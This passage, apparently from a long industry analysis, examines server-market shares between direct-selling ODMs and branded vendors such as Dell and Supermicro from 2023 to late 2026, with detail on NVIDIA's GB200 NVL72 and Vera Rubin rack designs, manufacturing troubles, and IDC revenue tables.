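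AI explains only part of the rise in direct buying. ODM Direct gained three points in 2017, when hyperscalers were mainly adding ordinary servers. In IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Shares, 2023*, Kuba Stolarski attributed growth in 2023 to spending on accelerated computing by hyperscalers and a few other large organizations, and described the rest of the market as in severe decline. In the first quarter of that year, unit shipments of cloud servers and storage fell 11.4% while average prices rose 29.7%, partly because of GPU systems, according to The Next Platform's *AI To The Rescue For Server And Storage Spending In Q1*.

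Higher revenue was therefore a poor guide to how well the ODMs were doing. At the 2023 prices above, one H100 server brought in as much revenue as 26 ordinary servers, but it would have earned its manufacturer at most about $8,000, compared with about $18,000 for the ordinary servers.

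## 2024 to early 2025: whole racks as the product, and the peak of direct purchasing

In 2023 server makers bought eight-GPU baseboards from NVIDIA and designed the rest of each machine themselves. For the next generation, Blackwell, NVIDIA designed the whole rack. It announced the GB200 NVL72 rack in 2024. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that most Blackwell GPUs went into racks of this type.

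The first racks shipped in November 2024, while direct purchasing was rising steeply. IDC put ODM Direct at 45.1% of world server revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and at 64.1% in the first quarter of 2025, its peak. The new racks suited large manufacturers and large buyers, but so few had shipped by March 2025 that they can account for only part of the increase.

### Inside the rack

Each of the rack's 18 compute trays contains two boards, and each board has two Blackwell GPUs and one NVIDIA Grace processor. That makes 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors. NVIDIA's *Hardware* lists nine more trays for switches, with two switch chips in each. Every switch chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU, so data can travel between any two GPUs through a single switch chip.

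Copper cables at the back of the rack connect the GPUs to the switches. SemiAnalysis calculates that the rack's 72 GPUs need 5,184 cables. Each GPU can transfer 7,200 gigabits per second in each direction at once, and one cable carries 200 gigabits per second in one direction, so each GPU needs 36 cables to send and 36 to receive.

Optical links would reach farther, but they need transceivers to convert electrical signals into light and back. SemiAnalysis calculates that 648 transceivers would have added about 19 kilowatts to the rack's power use and $550,000 to the cost of its parts, or $2.2 million to the price at NVIDIA's usual margin. Copper is cheaper and more reliable, but it works only over short distances, so the GPUs have to be close together. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025) shows the switch trays in the middle of the rack, with ten compute trays above them and eight below.

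The rack draws about 120 kilowatts. Eight power shelves of 33 kilowatts each convert the supply to about 50 volts and feed it to a metal bar at the back. Four shelves can carry the full load, so the rack keeps running if the other four fail. TrendForce put the draw at 140 kilowatts. I-Connect007 compares that with 60 to 80 kilowatts for a rack of the eight-GPU servers common in 2024.

Air alone can't carry away that much heat. Coolant flows through metal plates on the GPUs and processors, while fans cool the network cards and drives. Chu and colleagues describe the trays as 85% liquid-cooled. A tray connects to the power bar, the coolant pipes and the cables as it slides in. The whole rack weighs 1.36 metric tons, according to TechRadar.

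Many data centers could not power or cool such a rack, so NVIDIA also offered the GB200 NVL36x2, which spreads the 72 GPUs over two neighboring racks at about 66 kilowatts each. This version needs twice as many switch chips and about 10 kilowatts more in total. In July 2024, SemiAnalysis expected most buyers to choose it. The GB300 NVL72, which followed in 2025, kept the single-rack layout, and its GPUs were 50% faster at four-bit arithmetic, which saves time and memory by using less precise numbers.

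### Why connect 72 GPUs

A large AI model may not fit in the memory of one GPU, or may run too slowly on it, so developers split it across many GPUs. A GPU does no useful work while it waits for results from the others. NVIDIA presents the 72-GPU connection as a way to keep all the GPUs busy.

In an H100 server, the fast links connected only eight GPUs, at 450 gigabytes per second in each direction. A model that needed 16 GPUs had to send some of its data over the much slower network between servers. The GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second, while each GPU's network card carries 50 gigabytes per second. Sending nine gigabytes to another GPU therefore takes at least 0.01 seconds inside the rack and 0.18 seconds over the network.

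The benefit is greatest for models that need more than eight GPUs. A model that fits on eight gains little from fast links to the other 64 GPUs in the rack, and an eight-GPU server is easier to install. Hyperscalers kept buying those servers after the racks arrived, and Morgan Stanley expected the two designs to coexist for some time (*亚太数据中心市场洞察*, 2025).

### Problems in the factory

Chu and colleagues identify cables as the main point of failure in assembly. One set inside each compute tray connects the network cards to the sockets at the front, and workers could easily scratch these cables or damage their ends while fitting them into a crowded case. In January 2026, Jensen Huang presented a tray without internal cables for the next rack, Vera Rubin, and said the older tray took two hours to assemble. At that rate, the 18 compute trays for one rack take 36 hours.

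Engineers at NVIDIA's suppliers told the Financial Times about leaks in the cooling system, overheating, software bugs and faulty connections between chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. They traced the bugs and connection faults to the difficulty of synchronizing so many processors.

A manufacturer has to test the complete rack at full power to find such faults, so the factory needs as much electricity and cooling as a data center. If a factory ships 1,000 racks a month and tests each one for three days, about 100 racks are running at any time, and they draw 12 to 14 megawatts.

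Slow assembly and testing also tie up money. TweakTown reported a price of about $3 million per rack in 2024. A manufacturer that borrows this amount at 6% a year and waits 60 days for payment owes about $30,000 in interest. If it earns the same 2% to 3% as ODMs did on H100 servers, its margin is $60,000 to $90,000, so interest takes a third to a half of it. A manufacturer that receives the GPUs on consignment has to borrow much less.

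### Delays in late 2024 and early 2025

NVIDIA first had to correct a design flaw in the Blackwell chips, which it had done by October 2024. That month, Foxconn said it would ship its first racks in December from Taiwan, Mexico and the United States (Taipei Times (2024)). Dell shipped sooner. On November 18 its chief executive, Michael Dell, announced a shipment to CoreWeave and called it the first in the world, TrendForce reported.

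That month The Information reported that servers with 72 GPUs were overheating and that NVIDIA had revised the rack design several times. TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* (2025) summarizes a second report, from January, that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had reduced their orders, some of which had been worth $10 billion or more. Some customers were waiting for a revised rack or considering older chips. Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips in Phoenix, enough to fill roughly 700 racks, but OpenAI asked for older Hopper chips instead because of the delays.

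Shipment forecasts fell too. TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks May Delay in Shipment* (2024) warned in December that shipments might slip to the second and third quarters of 2025. In January, analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025* cut their 2025 estimate from 50,000–80,000 racks to 25,000–35,000.

Suppliers spent several months fixing the leaks and overheating. One engineer told the Financial Times that internal tests had revealed connection problems, which suppliers worked on with NVIDIA in early 2025. Volume shipments began at the end of the first quarter.

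NVIDIA also dropped a new board, called Cordelia, that it had planned for its next rack, the GB300. Cordelia would have let technicians replace a single GPU, but two suppliers reported trouble installing it. NVIDIA returned to the GB200 board, which made the GB300 easier to build but harder to repair than planned.

### Who could build and install the racks

These difficulties favored large manufacturers, which could pay for the power needed for testing and hold expensive inventory. Foxconn told reporters that it supplied about 80% of the rack's components other than GPUs and processors, including switches and cooling systems, compared with half in the hardware it usually assembled. Using fewer outside suppliers let it keep more of the revenue and left it with fewer companies to coordinate when a part failed.

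Smaller manufacturers also had trouble getting chips, because they first had to win a customer to which NVIDIA had allocated some, as Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* points out. Foxconn and Quanta already worked for the hyperscalers with the largest allocations.

Buyers also needed engineers, because they had to prepare buildings for liquid cooling and racks of more than 100 kilowatts, and many wanted to change NVIDIA's design. Amazon, for example, planned to use its own network cards. SemiAnalysis explains that this required an adapter board, a different cooling block, new heat simulations and a taller tray, all of which would delay Amazon's racks. Google avoided similar work by switching from Intel's network cards to NVIDIA's. A company without such engineers would have had to take the standard design or pay someone to adapt it.

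That left room for the brands, as Dell's early delivery to CoreWeave showed. HPE also shipped a GB200 rack for service providers and large enterprises, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVL72*. The rack made size and experience more valuable, but Dell and HPE had both, as well as customers who needed help with installation.

### Rack shipments in 2024 and 2025

Manufacturers shipped very few racks in 2024. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI server shipments* reports about 1,000 for the first quarter of 2025, followed by 1,500 in April alone. Foxconn built about 1,000 of the April racks, Quanta 300 to 400, and Wistron about 150. These figures cover the Taiwanese manufacturers and exclude racks from Dell, HPE and Supermicro.

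Shipments then grew quickly but unevenly. Morgan Stanley's *Why did GB200 NVL72 rack shipments fall in July?* (2025) estimates that the three manufacturers shipped about 2,500 racks in June and 2,000 in July. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics* (2025) reports that the bank's estimate had reached 5,500 a month by November.

Morgan Stanley's *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026* (Kao, Shih and Yen, 2026) gives a 2025 total of about 29,000 GB200 and GB300 racks, while the brokerage KGI gives 25,000. One likely reason for the difference is that Kao and colleagues convert Wistron's compute trays into an equivalent number of racks, although someone still had to assemble and test those racks. They say customers probably received fewer racks than their figures suggest. The first quarter contributed only about 4% of the year's racks on either total.

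The lower forecast from January 2025 was therefore about right, while KGI's (2025) mid-year forecast of 20,000 was too low. KGI's *Robust training & agentic AI demand to drive power, thermal, & optical* (2026) says that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the systems for 80% to 90% of demand, and lists Dell, Oracle and Microsoft among the major customers. A Dell-branded rack could therefore come from the same factories as one that Microsoft bought directly.

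### Why direct purchasing peaked

The table compares the quarter before the rack's arrival with the peak of direct purchasing. The figures come from two IDC releases, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025) and *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). IEIT Systems is a Chinese brand.

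| Seller | Third quarter 2024 | First quarter 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODM Direct | $31.5 billion | $60.3 billion | +$28.8 billion |
| Dell, Supermicro, IEIT Systems, Lenovo and HPE | $23.2 billion | $21.6 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| All others | $15.1 billion | $12.2 billion | −$2.9 billion |
| Total | $69.8 billion | $94.1 billion | +$24.3 billion |

Most of the ODMs' gain came from new spending. Other vendors' combined sales fell by $4.5 billion, which would account for only 16% of that gain even if all of it had moved to the ODMs. If the other vendors' sales had stayed level, ODM Direct would still have reached 61.1% of the market.

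Some of the $4.5 billion probably didn't move to the ODMs. Hsiao's *Global server market, 1Q 2025* found that the brands did poorly that quarter because enterprises had become more cautious about buying. A company that postpones an order from HPE lowers HPE's revenue without buying from Quanta instead.

The brands did not win their usual share of the new business. If the vendors outside ODM Direct had kept their earlier 54.9% of the market, they would have sold $51.6 billion of servers in early 2025, nearly $18 billion more than they did. The shortfall would mean that customers had switched suppliers only if those behind the growth had normally bought from brands, but most of them were probably hyperscalers that already bought directly.

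IDC doesn't publish server revenue by customer, but the location of the spending supports this explanation. The United States accounted for 56% of server revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024, as IDC first reported it, and about 68% in the next quarter. KGI's figures imply that the five largest American cloud companies spent about $78 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2025. ODM Direct sales equaled more than three quarters of that amount. Since the five also had to pay for buildings and power, either other companies bought some of the servers or IDC counted some sales before the customers recorded the spending.

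The estimate of switching is also sensitive to revisions. IDC first put ODM Direct's share for the fourth quarter of 2024 at 47.3%, and *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) raised it to 50.5%. This added $4.9 billion to direct sales, more than the other vendors lost in total over the two quarters.

#### More machines or more expensive ones

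Revenue across the whole market rose 14% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while shipments fell 1% by Morgan Stanley's figures and 3.2% by Hsiao's. All of the growth therefore came from higher average revenue per server, which rose by 16% to 18%.

Direct sales grew in both number of servers and revenue per server. Morgan Stanley data in Reportify's *Datacenter Market Insights, Part 2* (2025) imply that ODMs sold about 1.31 million servers directly in the second quarter of 2024 and 1.85 million in the first quarter of 2025, an increase of 42%. If the number grew at a steady pace, it rose about 26% over the two quarters in the table, and revenue per server rose about 52%, accounting for roughly two thirds of the increase in direct sales. Even if all the extra servers were sold in those two quarters, revenue per server would still have risen 35%.

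By this measure, directly sold servers averaged about $32,500 each in early 2025, and other servers about $16,500. In 2013, the ODMs' servers had sold for less than half the price of other vendors' servers. Much of the change reflects the growing number of GPU servers, but the averages don't separate this effect from price increases for the same model.

*Market Share*, a Gartner report by Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), attributes even more of the growth to prices. It reports that shipments fell 1.5% over the year to the second quarter of 2025 while the average price rose 92.8%. Gartner counted 2.94 million servers in that quarter, far fewer than Morgan Stanley's 3.9 million one quarter earlier, so the two probably define a server differently.

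#### How much the new rack contributed

At $3 million each, the 1,000 racks of the first quarter of 2025 were worth about $3 billion, or a tenth of the increase in direct sales. IDC's data are consistent with a much larger contribution. Revenue from servers without x86 processors, which include the GB200 because Grace uses the Arm design, rose by $15.9 billion over the two quarters, from $12.4 billion to $28.3 billion. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Value Will Reach 366 billion in 2025* (2025) mainly credits rack-scale systems for the growth of Arm servers, and Tom's Hardware took the vast majority of them to be GB200 racks. If GB200 racks accounted for the whole $15.9 billion and were all sold directly, they would explain 55% of the increase in direct sales.

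That sum would pay for about 5,300 racks, so the two estimates can't both describe finished racks. Manufacturers may have sold many trays that only later became working racks. This would fit an estimate by Baron Fung of Dell'Oro that Blackwell already made up more than half of NVIDIA's high-end GPU shipments in that quarter (Fierce Network's *Dell’Oro Group*), although some of those GPUs went into eight-GPU servers. The category also includes servers with cloud companies' own Arm processors. The rack probably contributed well over a tenth, but it can't have contributed more than 55%.

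Several smaller causes also raised direct sales. Meta feared American tariffs on machines from Mexico and bought ordinary servers early, which raised sales at the peak but reduced them in later quarters. Google was replacing its ordinary servers with a newer model. IDC's figures imply about $8 billion of revenue from servers with custom chips or FPGAs.

### Expectations for the branded makers

Forecasters in the first half of 2025 mostly expected hyperscalers and their manufacturers to keep leading the market. In March, DIGITIMES predicted that Foxconn would gain more shipment share than any other large ODM because of Microsoft's orders for ordinary servers and the GB200. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Near 88% in FY2Q26 Data Center Revenue* (2025) added that Oracle's growing demand for racks went mainly to Foxconn.

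In June, IDC forecast server revenue of $366 billion for the year, which left an average of about $90 billion for each remaining quarter, slightly less than in the first. Actual revenue for the year was $444 billion.

Some forecasts suggested that the brands would also get orders. In *Blackwell to Account for Over 80% of NVIDIA’s High-End GPU Shipments* (2025), TrendForce expected Supermicro, along with Foxconn and Quanta, to benefit from Oracle's expansion. In July KGI expected GB200 and GB300 racks to sell beyond the hyperscalers to neoclouds, government-backed AI projects and enterprises, many of which buy from the brands.

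## Mid-2025 to late 2026: branded server makers regain share

The ODM Direct share of world server revenue fell from its peak of 64.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 50.2% a year later, while Dell's share rose from 6.3% to 16.5%. The table gives IDC's figures in billions of dollars, with market shares in parentheses. It combines three releases by Seminara and Fernandez with the latest one, by Stolarski and colleagues.

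| Quarter | Total | ODM Direct | Dell | Supermicro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third 2024 | 69.8 | 31.5 (45.1%) | 6.8 (9.7%) | 5.2 (7.4%) |
| Fourth 2024 | 82.2 | 41.5 (50.5%) | 5.5 (6.7%) | 5.0 (6.1%) |
| First 2025 | 94.1 | 60.3 (64.1%) | 5.9 (6.3%) | 4.1 (4.3%) |
| Second 2025 | 109.4 | 66.3 (60.6%) | 8.4 (7.7%) | 5.2 (4.7%) |
| Third 2025 | 112.4 | 66.8 (59.4%) | 9.3 (8.3%) | 4.5 (4.0%) |
| Fourth 2025 | 125.3 | 66.6 (53.2%) | 12.6 (10.0%) | 11.7 (9.3%) |
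| First 2026 | 122.6 | 61.5 (50.2%) | 20.3 (16.5%) | 9.3 (7.6%) |
| Second 2026 | 166.3 | 89.7 (53.9%) | 22.2 (13.4%) | 10.2 (6.1%) |

IDC had not published figures for the third quarter of 2026 by early December. A year earlier it released them on December 11.

In the second quarter of 2026, the brands had taken share from the ODMs compared with a year earlier, and IDC reported that they were still gaining. But ODM Direct's share rose 3.7 points from the previous quarter, because direct sales grew 46% while Dell's grew 10%.

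### Where the growth went

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, world server revenue grew by $56.9 billion. Direct sales by ODMs accounted for $23.3 billion of the increase, or 41%. Dell took $13.9 billion (24%), Supermicro $5.0 billion (9%), Lenovo $4.2 billion (7%) and HPE $1.9 billion (3%). Sales by the Chinese brand IEIT Systems fell by $0.4 billion, and the remaining vendors together added $9.0 billion.

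Direct sales still grew by 35%, but the market grew by 52%. If the ODMs had kept their share of 60.6%, they would have sold $11.2 billion more. Dell sold $9.5 billion more than it would have at its old share, which made up most of the brands' recovery. Supermicro and Lenovo made smaller gains, while HPE and IEIT Systems lost share.

The results depend heavily on which quarters are compared. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, the ODMs took only 4% of the growth and Dell took half. Four-quarter totals are steadier. ODM Direct's share of revenue fell from 56.1% in the four quarters to June 2025 to 54.0% in the next four. Dell's share rose from 7.5% to 12.2% and Supermicro's from 5.5% to 6.8%, while the combined share of all other vendors fell from 30.9% to 27.0%, a drop nearly twice as large as the ODMs'.

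The latest IDC release also implies that the growth came almost equally from GPU servers ($19.2 billion), servers with custom chips or FPGAs ($19.4 billion) and ordinary servers without accelerators ($18.4 billion). Cloud companies that design their own chips mostly buy the servers directly. If ODMs had sold every server with custom chips that way, their direct share of the rest of the market would have dropped from about 57% to 45%. The real drop was smaller because Huawei, for example, sells servers with its own AI chips under its own name. But sales of custom-chip servers probably offset part of the share that ODMs lost in GPU and ordinary servers.

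### Who the new buyers are

Kuba Stolarski of IDC said the notable shift in the second quarter of 2026 was in who is buying. Neoclouds are expanding quickly, governments are paying for national AI computing, and enterprises are starting to run AI agents. Seminara and Fernandez counted government programs in more than 40 countries by mid-2026.

Programs outside the United States have contributed little to the total so far. Canada's server revenue tripled in a year and revenue in the Middle East and Africa rose 68.8%, but both markets are small. IDC's regional figures imply that these two markets, Japan, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe together added only about $3 billion, or 5% of the world's growth. Western Europe added about $3.5 billion. The United States added nearly $40 billion, or 70%, and its share of the world market rose slightly. If new buyers drove the brands' recovery,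 most of those buyers probably have their data centers in the United States.

Dell's customers include CoreWeave and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to Parameter's *Dell stock gains as strong AI demand powers past Q3 revenue miss*. Dell also agreed to supply the cloud company Iren with NVIDIA GB300 systems that Microsoft will use. Under IDC's rules, the sale counts as Dell's, even though Microsoft is a hyperscaler that also buys racks from ODMs. Some of the apparent shift to new buyers is therefore hyperscalers getting computing power through other companies, but nobody has published how much.

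Dell doesn't publish enough to answer the question for its own sales. When an analyst asked in early 2026 for AI orders by type of customer, Dell said it tracks neoclouds, governments and enterprises separately but would not give the split. Its chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, later said that governments and enterprises were the fastest-growing parts of the AI backlog, according to MarketBeat's *Dell Technologies Sees $60 Billion in AI Orders*. They could still be a small part of the backlog.

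Dell attributes most of its AI revenue to "a relatively small number of large customers and cloud service providers", according to a company filing quoted by Observer, even though more than 7,500 customers use what it calls AI Factories. CNA's *Dell lifts annual forecasts after record quarter on surging AI server demand* describes these as bundles of servers, storage, networking and software.

One customer accounted for 12% of Dell's revenue in the year to January 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts. No customer had reached 10% in the two previous years. Dell's growth forecasts imply total revenue of about $113 billion that year, so this customer spent roughly $13.6 billion, nearly all of it on servers, storage and networking. Dell's AI servers brought in about $25 billion, so if the customer bought little besides AI servers, it accounted for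 around half of that business.

### What Dell sells them

A large AI order starts with design work. On its September earnings call, Dell (2026) told investors that some customers need more than 50 unique designs for their workloads, power supply, cooling and buildings. The company put the usual time from first request to deployment at about 100 days. A hyperscaler can do this design work itself and send a finished specification to a manufacturer such as Quanta, but a neocloud with a few hundred employees would first have to hire people to do it.

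Dell also tests the complete rack before shipping it and says it can have the rack running within six hours of delivery. Clarke claims that on large installations this gets a customer's AI model producing output four to six weeks sooner than competitors can. If a neocloud expects to rent out a rack for four years, four to six weeks is 2% to 3% of that time, about the same percentage that ODMs earned as a margin on H100 servers. Michael Dell told investors that customers earn more by starting early than they pay for the service, which the arithmetic makes plausible, although both men are describing their own product.

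The buyer has to pass a credit check first. Dell wants to see a neocloud's unredacted contracts with its own customers. A neocloud usually pays for its servers out of the rent those customers will pay, so Dell has to judge them as well as the neocloud. Dell checks the buyer's finances again before production begins and discusses with large buyers what they can pay week by week.

Observer reports that Dell provides some buyers with short-term financing for the period between ordering servers and the day they start running. Dell's lending has not grown with its sales. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $14.0 billion of financing receivables at the start of May 2026, slightly less than in January. Customers' ordinary unpaid bills rose from $17.6 billion to $25.9 billion over the same period.

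Dell relies heavily on credit from its suppliers. Between January and October 2026 its inventory grew by $19.0 billion, while the amount it owed suppliers grew by $24.2 billion, more than enough to cover the additional parts and unfinished machines. A small neocloud could hardly get such terms from chip and memory makers, which gives it another reason to buy through Dell.

### Results for the autumn of 2026

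In the quarter that ended on October 30, 2026, Dell sold $22.0 billion of AI servers, almost four times as much as a year earlier. It took $60.2 billion of new AI orders, up from $12.3 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Its backlog at the end of the quarter was $132.3 billion, up from $18.4 billion a year earlier.

Dell expects to sell about $23.5 billion of AI servers in the next quarter. At that rate, the backlog would last more than five quarters. The backlog covers nearly 100 sites, averaging over $1.3 billion each. Clarke said in November that no customer had asked to reschedule. Dell has not disclosed how much of the backlog is for Southeast Asia, where a halt in shipments has affected its customers.

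Supermicro's sales grew even faster. Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro's Q1 Revenue Nearly Quadruples To $20B* reports sales of $19.95 billion for the quarter to September, up from $5.02 billion a year earlier. *Super Micro Computer Quartalszahlen* (2026) puts the previous quarter's sales at $11.1 billion, with 59% from AI products. That share then rose to 71%, so AI sales more than doubled in one quarter, to about $14 billion.

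One data center customer accounted for 44% of Supermicro's sales in that quarter, or about $8.8 billion. Lahiri's *Super Micro's AI Business Is Booming* puts the share at 28% for the year to June. Mark Long, the chief financial officer, said a single installation can now cost more than Supermicro sold in a whole quarter a year earlier. He expects the company to depend less on such customers as its enterprise and government business grows. Supermicro forecasts sales of $72 billion to $82 billion in the year to June 2027, but losing one such customer could cause it to miss that forecast.

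HPE is growing too, but it remains a much smaller seller of AI servers. Its server revenue rose 94.7% to $8.8 billion in the quarter to October, according to Asianet Newsable's *HPE Stock Drops 8% After-Hours*. It took $5.7 billion of AI orders and had an AI backlog of $10.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *HPE Stock On Track For Biggest Single-Day Loss In Over 18 Months*. That backlog was about 8% of Dell's. Antonio Neri, HPE's chief executive, expects shortages of memory and other parts to last until at least the second half of 2028.

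### Why the direct share fell

New buyers are the obvious explanation for the fall in the ODM Direct share, and Dell's and Supermicro's results support it. The two companies found several very large customers outside the usual hyperscaler supply chain, or at least one step removed from it. But the share could have fallen for other reasons too.

#### The timing of large orders

Hyperscalers buy in bursts. Direct sales stayed between $66 billion and $67 billion for three quarters in 2025, dropped to $61.5 billion in early 2026 and then jumped to $89.7 billion. Any comparison that starts at the 2025 peak in direct sales' market share therefore exaggerates the brands' recovery. Averaged over four quarters, that share fell by only two points.

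Individual orders have become large enough to change worldwide market shares. Supermicro's revenue rose by $7.2 billion between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, more than half of the market's growth, and ODM Direct's share fell six points, though its sales did not fall significantly. A $5 billion installation equals 3% of world server revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If a customer had moved one such order from Supermicro to Quanta, ODM Direct's share that quarter would have been 56.9% instead of 53.9%.

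Timing also seems to matter when counting machines. In the second quarter of 2026, American hyperscalers bought 11.6% more servers than in the first, while the brands shipped 5.6% fewer, according to DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026). Many of the hyperscalers' additional machines were ordinary computing and storage servers, which they need to run AI agents. The brands had more trouble getting parts, and enterprises were less willing to accept higher prices.

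ODM Direct probably lost share again in the third quarter. Dell's revenue from servers and networking was about $10 billion higher in the quarter to October than in the quarter to July, and Supermicro's sales rose by almost $9 billion. If other vendors' sales stayed level, the ODMs would have needed another $22 billion in sales, about 25% more, to keep their 53.9% share. Yet American hyperscalers bought 1.3% fewer servers than in the second quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調：2026年第3季全球伺服器出貨季減0.8% 第4季Arm架構新機放量*, a Taiwanese news report on DIGITIMES data, so the ODMs could have kept their share only if they sold much more expensive machines. However, Dell's quarter ends a month after IDC's, so some of its increase will appear in IDC's fourth-quarter figures.

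Branded server makers may lose share in the fourth quarter of 2026. Lee and Li (2026), in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*, report a forecast of 4.89 million servers worldwide, 5.5% more than in the third quarter. DIGITIMES expects American hyperscalers to buy 13% more, and Dell, Supermicro and HPE together to ship 6.5% fewer. Meta's share of all servers would rise from 13.4% to 19%, while Dell's would fall because shipments of AI servers to large customers have paused.

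#### Memory prices

The average price of an ordinary server rose 33.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, largely because of memory. This would raise the brands' share of revenue if they sold more ordinary servers than the ODMs did. At the previous year's prices, world revenue from ordinary servers would have been about $12.9 billion lower. If all of that extra revenue went to the brands, ODM Direct's market share would have been 58.4% without the price increase, and the increase would explain two thirds of the fall from 60.6%. If half went to the ODMs, their share would have been 54.2% without the increase, and the increase would explain almost none of the fall.

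The second assumption fits the evidence better, since ODMs accounted for nearly half of all servers sold in early 2025, according to Morgan Stanley. Prices for GPU servers rose even more, by 43.6%, but IDC doesn't publish separate prices for ODMs and brands.

Prices mattered a lot for Dell. Ordinary servers and networking accounted for 39% of the growth in its server business in the quarter to October, so AI orders are only part of its recovery. In June, S&P Global (2026) reported management's view that growth in ordinary servers came mainly from volume, with some customers buying early. By December, Clarke said that Dell sold fewer servers at higher prices, partly because of inflation and partly because customers wanted more processor cores and memory in each machine.

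Replacing old servers may not restore the volume. Clarke told investors in September that customers still had 1.2 million Dell servers from the 14th generation or earlier, and that one current model can replace six to eight of them. Replacing them all would take only 150,000 to 200,000 new machines, about 5% of the ordinary servers sold worldwide in a quarter.

Shortages also helped companies that could get parts. Dell moved memory from its PC business to servers, a change that took about six months and started to affect sales in October. That came too late to explain the ten percentage points of ordinary server market share that Dell says it gained in the previous two quarters, but it may help Dell keep them.

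#### Accounting

An ODM's reported direct sales can fall while it builds the same number of machines. This could happen if a customer switches to consignment or if a hyperscaler decides to buy and install its own accelerators. The second change also takes the server out of the GPU category used by Seminara and Fernandez. The number of GPU servers fell 10.8% in the year to mid-2026, which is consistent with more purchases of this kind, but also with rationing or a move to fewer, larger systems. IDC doesn't report how many servers changed category.

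Revisions to the data could have as large an effect. IDC later raised ODM Direct's share for the fourth quarter of 2024 by 3.2 points. A similar revision for the second quarter of 2026 would bring the share to 57.1% and remove almost half of the fall over the year.

Neither possibility much affects the figures for the brands, because Dell's and Supermicro's reports to investors confirm that their sales grew very fast. Accounting could have hidden some growth at the ODMs. Most likely, large customers outside the hyperscalers caused Dell's and Supermicro's rise, while the timing of hyperscaler orders made the ODMs' loss of share look larger than it was.

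### Who builds the branded servers

A customer that switches from Quanta to Dell may still receive servers that Quanta built. Dell discloses in its annual accounts only that a limited number of contract manufacturers assemble "a portion" of its products. No public source gives the share of branded AI servers that ODMs build.

DIGITIMES expects Taiwanese manufacturers to ship 88.9% of the world's servers of all kinds in the fourth quarter of 2026. If about 47% of servers are direct sales, as in Morgan Stanley's figures for early 2025, other vendors sell the remaining 53%. Even if Taiwanese companies built every directly sold server, they would also have to build servers equal to about 42% of the world total for other vendors. That is at least roughly four in five of the servers those vendors sell. The estimate is only approximate because the two figures come from different firms and are more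 than a year apart.

Most of the servers in that count are ordinary ones, but KGI's estimate for NVIDIA's rack-scale systems is about as high. It estimates that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron make 80% to 90% of these systems, for customers that include Dell.

Supermicro is a partial exception because it assembles servers itself and is adding factories. Its growth takes some production away from the large ODMs, but its share of world server revenue rose by only 1.3 percentage points between the two four-quarter periods. DIGITIMES expects Quanta's lead over other Taiwanese manufacturers to widen in late 2026, when new machines for Meta should bring Quanta's share to 25% of all servers shipped worldwide. Sales have spread to more sellers since early 2025, but there is little sign that manufacturing has become less concentrated.

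## 2025 and 2026: chip designers take over the design of the rack

NVIDIA designed the whole Blackwell rack in 2024, but hyperscalers still changed a good deal of it, especially the front half of each compute tray. The next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, leaves them much less to change. NVIDIA presented it in January 2026, and manufacturers began volume production in the second half of the year. AMD bought a server company for its rack designers, and Broadcom took orders for complete racks. Manufacturers' main alternative was building servers around the cloud companies' own chips, a business that more than tripled in a year.

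### Inside the Vera Rubin tray

NVIDIA's Rubin rack has the same layout as its predecessor, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in 18 compute trays, plus nine switch trays. It draws 180 to 220 kilowatts, compared with 120 to 140 kilowatts for the earlier rack. NVIDIA still offers Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU servers, but it has dropped the version that spread 72 GPUs over two less demanding racks.

Chu and colleagues describe six types of module in each compute tray. Customers may substitute their own design for only three of them.

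| Module | Number per tray | Contents or purpose | Replaceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 2 | Two Rubin GPUs, one Vera processor and the processor's memory | No |
| Orchid | 4 | Two network cards, their sockets and a slot for a drive | No |
| Midplane | 1 | Upright circuit board that connects the back of the tray to the front | No |
| Power delivery | 1 | Converts 50 volts to 12 for the modules at the front | Yes |
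| BlueField-4 | 1 | Processor and network card for traffic with the rest of the data center | Yes |
| System management | 1 | Monitoring and security | Yes |

The midplane replaces the data cables that caused so much trouble in the GB200. In the GB200 tray, the network chips sat at the back, near the GPUs, while their sockets were at the front. A network signal of 200 gigabits per second fades too much over a long distance on a circuit board, so it needed a cable. NVIDIA moved the network chips to the front, next to the sockets. Signals now travel the long distance, about half a meter, before they reach the network chip, when each lane carries only 64 gigabits per second, which a good circuit board can handle.

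Such boards are expensive. Chu and colleagues estimate that the new tray has about 2.3 times as much high-end board area as the GB300's, and the materials are better. They think faster assembly and fewer faulty trays more than make up for the cost. The tray still has some power cables, although NVIDIA calls it cableless. Tom's Hardware counted two cables in all.

NVIDIA also removed the fans. Every module has its own metal cooling plate, attached at L6, as soon as the circuit board is ready, rather than at L10 as in earlier trays. Final tray assembly now consists mostly of pushing finished modules into connectors, and more of the skilled work happens at the board stage, where Wistron and Foxconn are the main suppliers.

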